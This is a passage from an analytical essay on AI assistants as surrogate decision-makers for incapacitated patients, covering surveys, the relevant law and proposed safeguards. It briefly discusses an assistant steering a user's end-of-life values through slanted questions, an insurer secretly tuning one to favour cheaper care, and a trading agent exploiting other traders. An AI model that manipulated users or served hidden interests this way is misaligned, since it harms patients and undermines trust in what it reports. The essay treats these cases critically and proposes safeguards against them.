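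The largest difference may be scale. A daughter who leans too far towards refusing treatment for her parent affects one patient. If a model advises on a million patients and changes the decision for 2% of them, it affects 20,000, even if no single case looks suspicious. The same model might have talked with those patients for years beforehand. If it had led many of them to value independence more, developers who trained the next version on their conversations would find that people value independence more, and the new version would reflect this.

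Scale also has advantages, because researchers can compare a model's errors across thousands of patients and correct them all at once, which they can't do with a single surrogate like Ruth's daughter. This only protects people if someone outside the company can make the comparison, and it comes too late for patients who have already died.

### What surrogates and doctors think

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 Americans who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult within the past three years. Most had known the patient for at least 20 years. Twenty-one said they would support using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. One woman, who was making decisions for her husband of over 60 years, thought that other people's contributions to such a tool might reassure surrogates that they weren't alone.

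But 24 of the 26 thought that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the predictor. They reasoned that surrogates should have the authority because they have the responsibility. This is a good argument against giving authority to a system that bears no responsibility. It is less convincing as a reason to let surrogates override the patient's own instructions, since a trustee who is responsible for someone's money is not allowed to ignore her instructions about how to manage it.

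Howard and colleagues think this conflicts with the priorities of most patients, who care more about getting the treatment they would choose than about sparing their relatives stress. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because most patients in the survey that Jardas and colleagues cited would still leave their families in charge.

At least two of the five surrogates who opposed the predictor thought that a surrogate should choose what is medically best rather than use substituted judgment. Their view isn't unusual. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. Five of the 26 surrogates also feared that hospitals would use a predictor to deny people expensive care.

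The 400 German physicians surveyed in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* were more hesitant. Asked about risks, 146 mentioned dehumanised decisions and 55 mentioned doctors relying too much on the AI. Asked about benefits, 122 mentioned speed and 88 mentioned objectivity or reduced bias. More than 70% fully agreed that they would want to be able to retrace how the AI had reached its result. They had a higher opinion of clinical ethics consultations, which one physician valued for making staff and relatives stop and ask whether their actions were good for the patient.

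Both studies asked about imagined tools, and Howard and colleagues did their interviews before the Covid-19 pandemic. People who have since confided in a chatbot for years might answer differently. The participants' answers also can't settle who has the right to decide, because surrogates and doctors have an interest in keeping their roles.

### Thin records and unusual values

A system can outperform relatives on average and still treat some patients much worse. Suppose that it is right about 85% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, and about 35% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is

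$$0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.35 = 80\%$$

If relatives are right 68% of the time in both groups, replacing them raises average accuracy by 12 points but roughly halves accuracy for the minority.

Ahmad gives reasons to expect gaps of this kind. Medical records reflect the institution's perspective and often leave out what marginalised patients want. Two patients with the same illness may also reason very differently, one from personal independence and the other from religious duty. A daughter would probably know which describes her mother, while a system with little personal data has to assume the more common view. One of the German physicians said that healthy people often can't imagine living with a disability, whereas many disabled people report a good quality of life and want every treatment. A model that learned mostly from healthy people's answers could recommend letting disabled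 patients die.

Making the recommendations equal across groups wouldn't necessarily help. In the United States, Black patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. Ahmad warns that if developers forced a model to recommend these orders at the same rate for every group, its recommendations could stop reflecting real differences in what people want. But some of these differences have unjust causes. Howard and colleagues cite research that partly attributes some Black Americans' preference for aggressive treatment to doubt that staff will do everything they can for them.

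Mr T's doctors faced this problem when one of them cited a model in which being Black predicted wanting more treatment. If they followed the model, they might give him invasive treatment because other people distrust hospitals, but if they ignored it, they might dismiss a preference he really held. Sharadin thinks that some information should never count, such as an abused woman's belief that she deserves to suffer. He expects reasonable people to disagree about what else to exclude, and about whether religion should count for more than ethnicity. He would give equal weight to every reasonable model, much as a hospital might ask a new spouse and an adult child to decide together. But a spouse and a child can share what they know and change their minds, while averaging two models adds no new information.

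Patients like Mr T may have the most to gain from an AI surrogate, but it may also represent them worst. Ruth's daughter can object if the AI is wrong about Ruth, but Mr T has nobody who would notice a mistake.

### Could the assistant be part of Ruth?

A different argument would give the assistant standing without comparing it to a relative. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical paper, proposes that a deeply personalised agent can become part of its user's "Extended Self". It builds on a 1998 argument by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a tool can be part of someone's mind if it is reliably available, the person automatically endorses its contents, and it is integrated into their thinking. In their best-known example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he needs to know in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory.

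If Ruth's assistant were part of her mind in this sense, doctors who consulted it would in a way be asking Ruth herself. One objection is that she can't endorse anything while unconscious. A defender could answer that Otto's notebook still holds his beliefs while he sleeps. But the notebook holds only what Otto has already accepted. By the same reasoning, a statement about independence that Ruth read and approved might count as part of her memory, but a new answer from the assistant about ventilators wouldn't.

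*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield* warns about this kind of closeness. It describes a hypothetical investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her decisions. When the agent begins to exploit less-informed traders, she doesn't intervene because its trades still feel like her own. The paper predicts that people will be slow to override a harmful agent while it feels most like part of themselves. It reports no experiment that tests this, but the prediction fits Fell's finding that people trusted agents they had helped to build more than the agents' accuracy justified.

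If the prediction is right, Ruth would have been least likely to correct the assistant when she felt that it spoke for her, so that feeling would be a poor basis for giving it standing. Treating the assistant as part of Ruth would not make the insurer's influence any more acceptable, because it would mean that the insurer had secretly interfered with her mind.

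## What authority and safeguards would make it legitimate?

Ruth's explicit permission might give the assistant standing even if her feeling that it speaks for her can't. The man who appointed his cousin gave her an authority she hadn't had before, and Ruth could have tried to do the same for her assistant while she was capable. But she would have been authorising it to report views she hadn't formed yet, and the assistant might already have influenced her decision to sign.

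### Permission for views not yet formed

People who appoint a surrogate can't foresee every question, but they can authorize the surrogate to decide questions they never considered. Under the optional form in Utah's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, which took effect in January 2026, the agent (the Act's word for an appointed surrogate) must by default follow the person's written instructions, even if something else seems better for her. By marking one line, she can let the agent apply them flexibly, in her best interests and based on what the agent knows about her.

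Ruth would be handing over more than that, because the assistant could also shape the views it was going to report. The value of her permission then depends on when she gives it. Before the first conversation, the assistant can't have influenced her, and she could agree to be asked hard questions about dying, but she can only guess what two years of conversations will be like. After two years, she knows far more about the assistant, but her trust in it may have come from the same conversations as her priority. It would be better to ask her at both points. Her early answer would show that she had chosen this way of working out her views, and her later one that she accepted where it had led. Neither answer would cover a slant that nobody had disclosed, such as an insurer's tuning of the assistant.

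Consent can be valid even when someone has influenced it. Patients, for example, often agree to an operation because a surgeon recommends it. Utah's Act doesn't require the person to be free of influence, but an adult witness must reasonably believe that the person is appointing the agent voluntarily and knowingly. The witness can't be the agent or the agent's spouse or live-in partner. By the same reasoning, an assistant couldn't vouch for its own appointment. But a witness who saw only the signing would miss two years of lopsided questions, so she would need at least a fair summary of them.

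The Act also requires the person to recognise whom she is appointing and understand their relationship. A cousin is easy to recognise, but a company can replace the model behind an assistant while keeping its name and voice, and Ruth might never notice. When giving permission, she would have to specify either a version of the model or the tests a replacement must pass before it takes over.

### Letting software draft the living will

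In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, critical care doctors Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya respond to Annoni's criticism of the P4 by proposing a P4-Assisted Living Will, or P4-LW. While still able to make her own decisions, a person formally consents to the use of a P4 and then checks that her living will fits her values. They think a complete and unchecked transfer of authority to software would probably be wrong, and call it "AI paternalism". Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could fill in a draft directive for the person to edit. They want explicit consent for each type of data, so that someone could allow the use of her medical records but not her emails.

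The P4-LW largely meets Annoni's objection where the person has read and approved a particular instruction, because approving it is a decision. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya also expect it to give doctors real-time guidance, presumably including on questions that the document doesn't cover. On those questions, the person has authorised the predictor but hasn't seen its answer. The predictor still has more authority than an ordinary P4, and authorising it resembles appointing a cousin to decide, knowing that the cousin will sometimes have to guess.

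She could also limit how much the predictions count. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the P3. Doctors and relatives could use a prediction only to aid discussion, follow it unless the surrogate objects, or follow it unless they have a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. Someone who trusted the software about pain relief but not about ventilators could choose a different role for each.

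Approving a draft is weaker evidence of what someone wants than writing one. Some patients in the default trials seem to have gone along with whichever option the form marked. A P4's draft fills in every answer, and the person has reason to think it reflects what she wants. Asking for her answers to the main questions before showing her the draft would reduce this problem, but it would also remove much of the convenience of automatic drafting.

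Funer and Hempeler want at least as much effort to go into helping people write directives as into building predictors, which they don't oppose. The website PREPARE for Your Care already helps users explore their values and talk to their families, and the app DiAD simulates life in future states of health so that users can record how they would want to be treated. A language model could add simpler explanations or point out conflicting instructions. Predictions could also prompt users to state their preferences. One proposed algorithm would show a user what share of similar people would want CPR if their chance of surviving to leave hospital were above 30%, and the user could then agree or disagree.

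Earp and colleagues reply that decades of promoting advance care planning have had little success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning affects medical decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler accept that the record is mixed, but think this is a reason to develop better tools. They cite another review, in which web-based programmes improved people's knowledge and led more of them to document their wishes. That doesn't answer the objection, because documenting a wish helps little if it doesn't affect care. But nobody has shown that a P4 improves care either.

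Software that helps someone write a directive has more influence over her than software that predicts her wishes from her old emails, because the predictor can't change what she already wrote. Funer and Hempeler warn that a drafting tool may nudge users towards certain ways of stating their values, or oversimplify a trade-off. Help with drafting has a better claim to authority because it ends in the person's own decision, but it also needs safeguards against influence more than prediction does.

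### What the law allows

In England and Wales, a person can sign a lasting power of attorney, which appoints someone to decide for her if she loses capacity. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an attorney for health and welfare must be an individual aged 18 or over. A trust corporation can serve only for property and financial affairs. Section 19 applies the same rules to court-appointed deputies. Ruth therefore couldn't have appointed her assistant. Under section 9, the person must have capacity when she signs, and the attorney must act in her best interests and respect any conditions she has set. Ruth could perhaps have appointed her daughter on condition that the daughter read the assistant's record before deciding.

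Utah's Act leads to the same result because it requires an agent to be an "individual", defined as an adult or an emancipated minor. Delaware's *DE SB309*, which follows the same model act, also requires an individual. But Utah lets people leave instructions about how others should make decisions for them, which seems to let someone ask her human agent to consult an AI.

Several US states have gone further by denying AI legal personhood. In April 2026, Tennessee enacted a measure that excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in the state's code (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*, 2025). The sponsor of a similar Oklahoma bill says he wants to stop companies from shifting blame onto their software (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). According to Fox News, the sponsor of an Ohio bill wants to keep AI from holding power of attorney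 or making medical decisions for someone else. But Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) lists marriage, company leadership and owning property among the things the bill would forbid, and doesn't mention powers of attorney.

Laws of this kind would prevent an AI from being the surrogate, but not from writing the recommendation that a human surrogate signs. The Ohio bill would also make an AI system's user or owner responsible for any harm the system causes. In a case like Ruth's, that could mean the company, the hospital or Ruth herself. Hawaii Senate's *Relating to the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) comes closer to addressing AI-written recommendations. It would require health care providers that use AI in consequential decisions about a patient to have a natural person review its outputs and validate or override them.

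Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes that people with disabilities keep their legal capacity and should have support in using it. In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention said that when a person's will and preferences can't be determined, even after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation" of them rather than on the person's best interests. An AI that searched Ruth's records could help with that interpretation. Article 12 also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, along with regular review by an independent body. Those concerns apply to Ruth's case, though the article doesn't define how much influence is undue.

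The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative systems since February 2025. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, where significant harm is likely. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. An insurer that secretly tuned Ruth's assistant to favour cheaper care would risk breaking both bans. The steering assistant is a harder case because nobody planned its questions and each was honest.

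### A duty of loyalty

Utah's Act places a fiduciary duty on agents, which legally requires them to put the patient's interests ahead of their own. It also bars the owners and staff of a patient's nursing home from acting as her agent unless they are related to her or live with her as a couple. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues for a similar duty for conversational AI. He thinks a company that designs a system to seem like an understanding adviser takes on some of an adviser's obligations. The system should serve the user's interests, keep her information private, and disclose conflicts of interest. For example, if it recommends small-business loans and the company has taken money from payday lenders, it should tell her.

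Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty by saying the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it. Another objection is that a system that serves people's interests might override their wishes. He wants it to warn and advise, and to refuse only in extreme cases, but he admits the line is hard to draw. It is especially hard in Ruth's case, because if the assistant thought more time would be good for her, loyalty might seem to require it to argue for treatment, which would be another way of shaping the priority it later reported.

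A duty of loyalty would clearly forbid the insurer's tuning. It would offer less protection against the steering assistant, because nobody was profiting from its questions and a fiduciary can make honest mistakes. The duty would also have to require care in how the system asks about values, such as regular tests for lopsided questions. Companies would pay for those tests. Erickson also expects loyal systems to lose some engagement, because they would sometimes have to disagree with their users.

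### What each safeguard would catch

Other safeguards address different failures, and some have had more testing than others.

| Safeguard | Failure it could catch | Experience so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the person's answer before the AI gives its own | The person adopts the AI's answer, which then looks accurate | Sim and colleagues did this | She has to answer without help |
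| Testing on unseen cases | The AI describes her attractively but predicts her badly | Fell did this, as did Ellis and Huang | Many more questions |
| Recording how each value arose | The AI's words or reasons pass for hers | Marchegiani proposes a related tool | Loss of privacy |
| A second elicitor with a different design | One system's questions or wording slant her answers | Yun and colleagues compared chats with a questionnaire | More time, and perhaps a conflict to resolve |
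| Periodic renewal | Old views pass for current ones | Researchers have re-interviewed patients about treatment | Authority may lapse when she needs it |
| Revocation | She no longer trusts the AI | Established in law for human agents | She may revoke while confused or under pressure |
| Human sign-off | An obvious error goes through, or nobody is responsible | Proposed for AI in medicine | Time and attention |
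| Duty of loyalty | A company serves itself at her expense | Established for doctors and lawyers | Lost revenue and compliance costs |

**Recording answers first** takes little effort, and it showed that some people who agreed with ACPAgent had first answered differently. But it measures only the influence of the answer that follows. By the second year, Ruth's unaided answer would reflect a year of conversations, so someone would have had to record her views at the beginning.

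**Unseen cases** show whether an AI can predict a person's answers to questions they haven't discussed. The difficulty is getting enough of them from one person. If a system matches 16 of 20 new answers, the usual 95% range for its true accuracy is

$$0.8 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.62 \text{ to } 0.98$$

which could mean anything from a mediocre surrogate to an excellent one. With 100 questions, the range narrows to about 72% to 88%, but few seriously ill people would want to answer 100 questions about life support. Developers can pool results from many users to find out how a system performs in general, though that wouldn't show that it understands Ruth.

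**A record of how each value arose** would have to include the assistant's side of the conversations as well as the statements that Marchegiani's retriever returns. Few doctors could read two years of transcripts before a decision about a ventilator, so someone would have to summarise them, and it shouldn't be the assistant that took part.

**A second interviewer** could check for slanted questions while the person still has capacity. A nurse might ask about the same trade-off in the opposite order, or another program, which shouldn't run on the same model as the first, might begin by asking what more time would be worth to her. If her answer stays the same, it is less likely to depend on how the question was asked. If it changes, she can think about why, and her surrogate would at least know that the first answer was fragile if she lost capacity before resolving the difference.

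**Renewal** would work better if the form asked the main questions afresh, preferably after the person had spent some time away from the assistant, and only then showed last year's answers. Showing those answers first makes them the default, and asking only whether anything has changed isn't enough because people often misremember their old decisions. If someone forgets to renew, the old document could lose its binding force but remain as evidence. Under Utah's Act, a new instruction already replaces an older one wherever they conflict.

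**Revocation** should be easy even for someone who has become confused. Utah lets people revoke an appointment through any act that clearly shows they mean to, such as telling a nurse. Someone who lacks the capacity to write a directive can still disqualify a relative from deciding for her under the default rules, even without words. Similarly, if Ruth pushed the tablet away whenever the assistant began to describe her wishes, that could count as revocation. A relative might talk her into revoking the assistant's role, but a human surrogate would still be there to decide.

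**Human sign-off** is less likely to become a formality if the surrogate writes down her own view and reasons before she sees the AI's, just as the patient should have done earlier. There may not be time for this in intensive care. Her view also isn't necessarily an independent check, since it may come partly from conversations in which the patient repeated the assistant's suggestions.

### A shopping agent, an interview and Ruth's assistant

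Requiring every safeguard for every task would make most AI agents useless. A shopping agent acts for someone who can see what arrives, send it back and change the instructions. Suppose it makes 50 purchases a month and gets 4% of them wrong. If each approval takes a minute and each return takes 15, approving every purchase takes the user 50 minutes, while returning the two wrong ones takes 30. A spending limit, approval for expensive items and an easy way to switch the agent off would make more sense than approving everything.

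In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer and carries out tasks through chat apps. Users mostly described their values as met when they wrote about what the agent delivered, and as unmet when they wrote about supervising it. People may be more likely to post about supervision when something has gone wrong, so the study doesn't show how often supervision fails. But it does suggest that asking users to watch agents more closely would place a heavy burden on them.

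A shopping agent can still shape its user's tastes, for instance by repeatedly offering brands that pay its developer a commission. Returning one pair of shoes wouldn't reveal this, so the agent's loyalty to the user matters even for small purchases. Occasionally offering something outside the usual range would give her a chance to find out that she likes something else, and this doesn't require a witness or a second interviewer.

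An **advance-care interview** justifies more effort, because the person may never be able to correct the result. It has a clear purpose and takes place while she can still make her own decisions, so a hospital can build safeguards into it. She could answer the main questions on a form with no answers filled in, and only then discuss them with the AI and read its draft. The AI could then predict her answers to a few new cases, while a nurse separately asked her about the same cases. After correcting the draft, she could sign it before a witness and name a human surrogate. This might take an afternoon instead of an hour. Some people would give up, so the hospital should keep the first part short and make it useful on its own.

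She might also finish without reaching a view. The record should then note this and leave that question to her surrogate, because pressing her for an answer could create a preference that would look settled in the document. If she wants her family to decide, that also counts as her decision.

**Ruth's assistant** had no such starting point. She was talking about her illness, and nobody had told her that her doctors might treat the conversations as evidence. It would be absurd to require a witness for every chat, but when she began to talk about which treatments she would refuse, the assistant could have pointed out that she was discussing future care and suggested a proper interview with someone else. It could also have described the priority it thought she had, shown her which conversations supported it, and asked whether she wanted her doctors to see them. The co-reasoning Lang proposes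 would have been appropriate here, provided that someone other than the assistant also took part.

Once Ruth has lost capacity, most of these checks are impossible because she can't answer unseen cases, talk to a second interviewer or renew her permission. Her doctors can still look for answers she gave unaided before the conversations began, have someone independent examine the transcripts, and find out who tuned the assistant. A human surrogate can then weigh what they find against the emails and what Ruth's friends remember.

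Ruth never agreed even to let anyone read the transcripts. Earp and colleagues would let a surrogate consent on her behalf to the use of her data, within the usual legal and ethical limits. But Ruth may have told the assistant things about her daughter that she wouldn't have wanted her daughter to read. An independent reader could pass on only the parts that bear on treatment. If assistants routinely warned people that doctors might read their conversations, users could decide for themselves, but some would talk less openly about dying.
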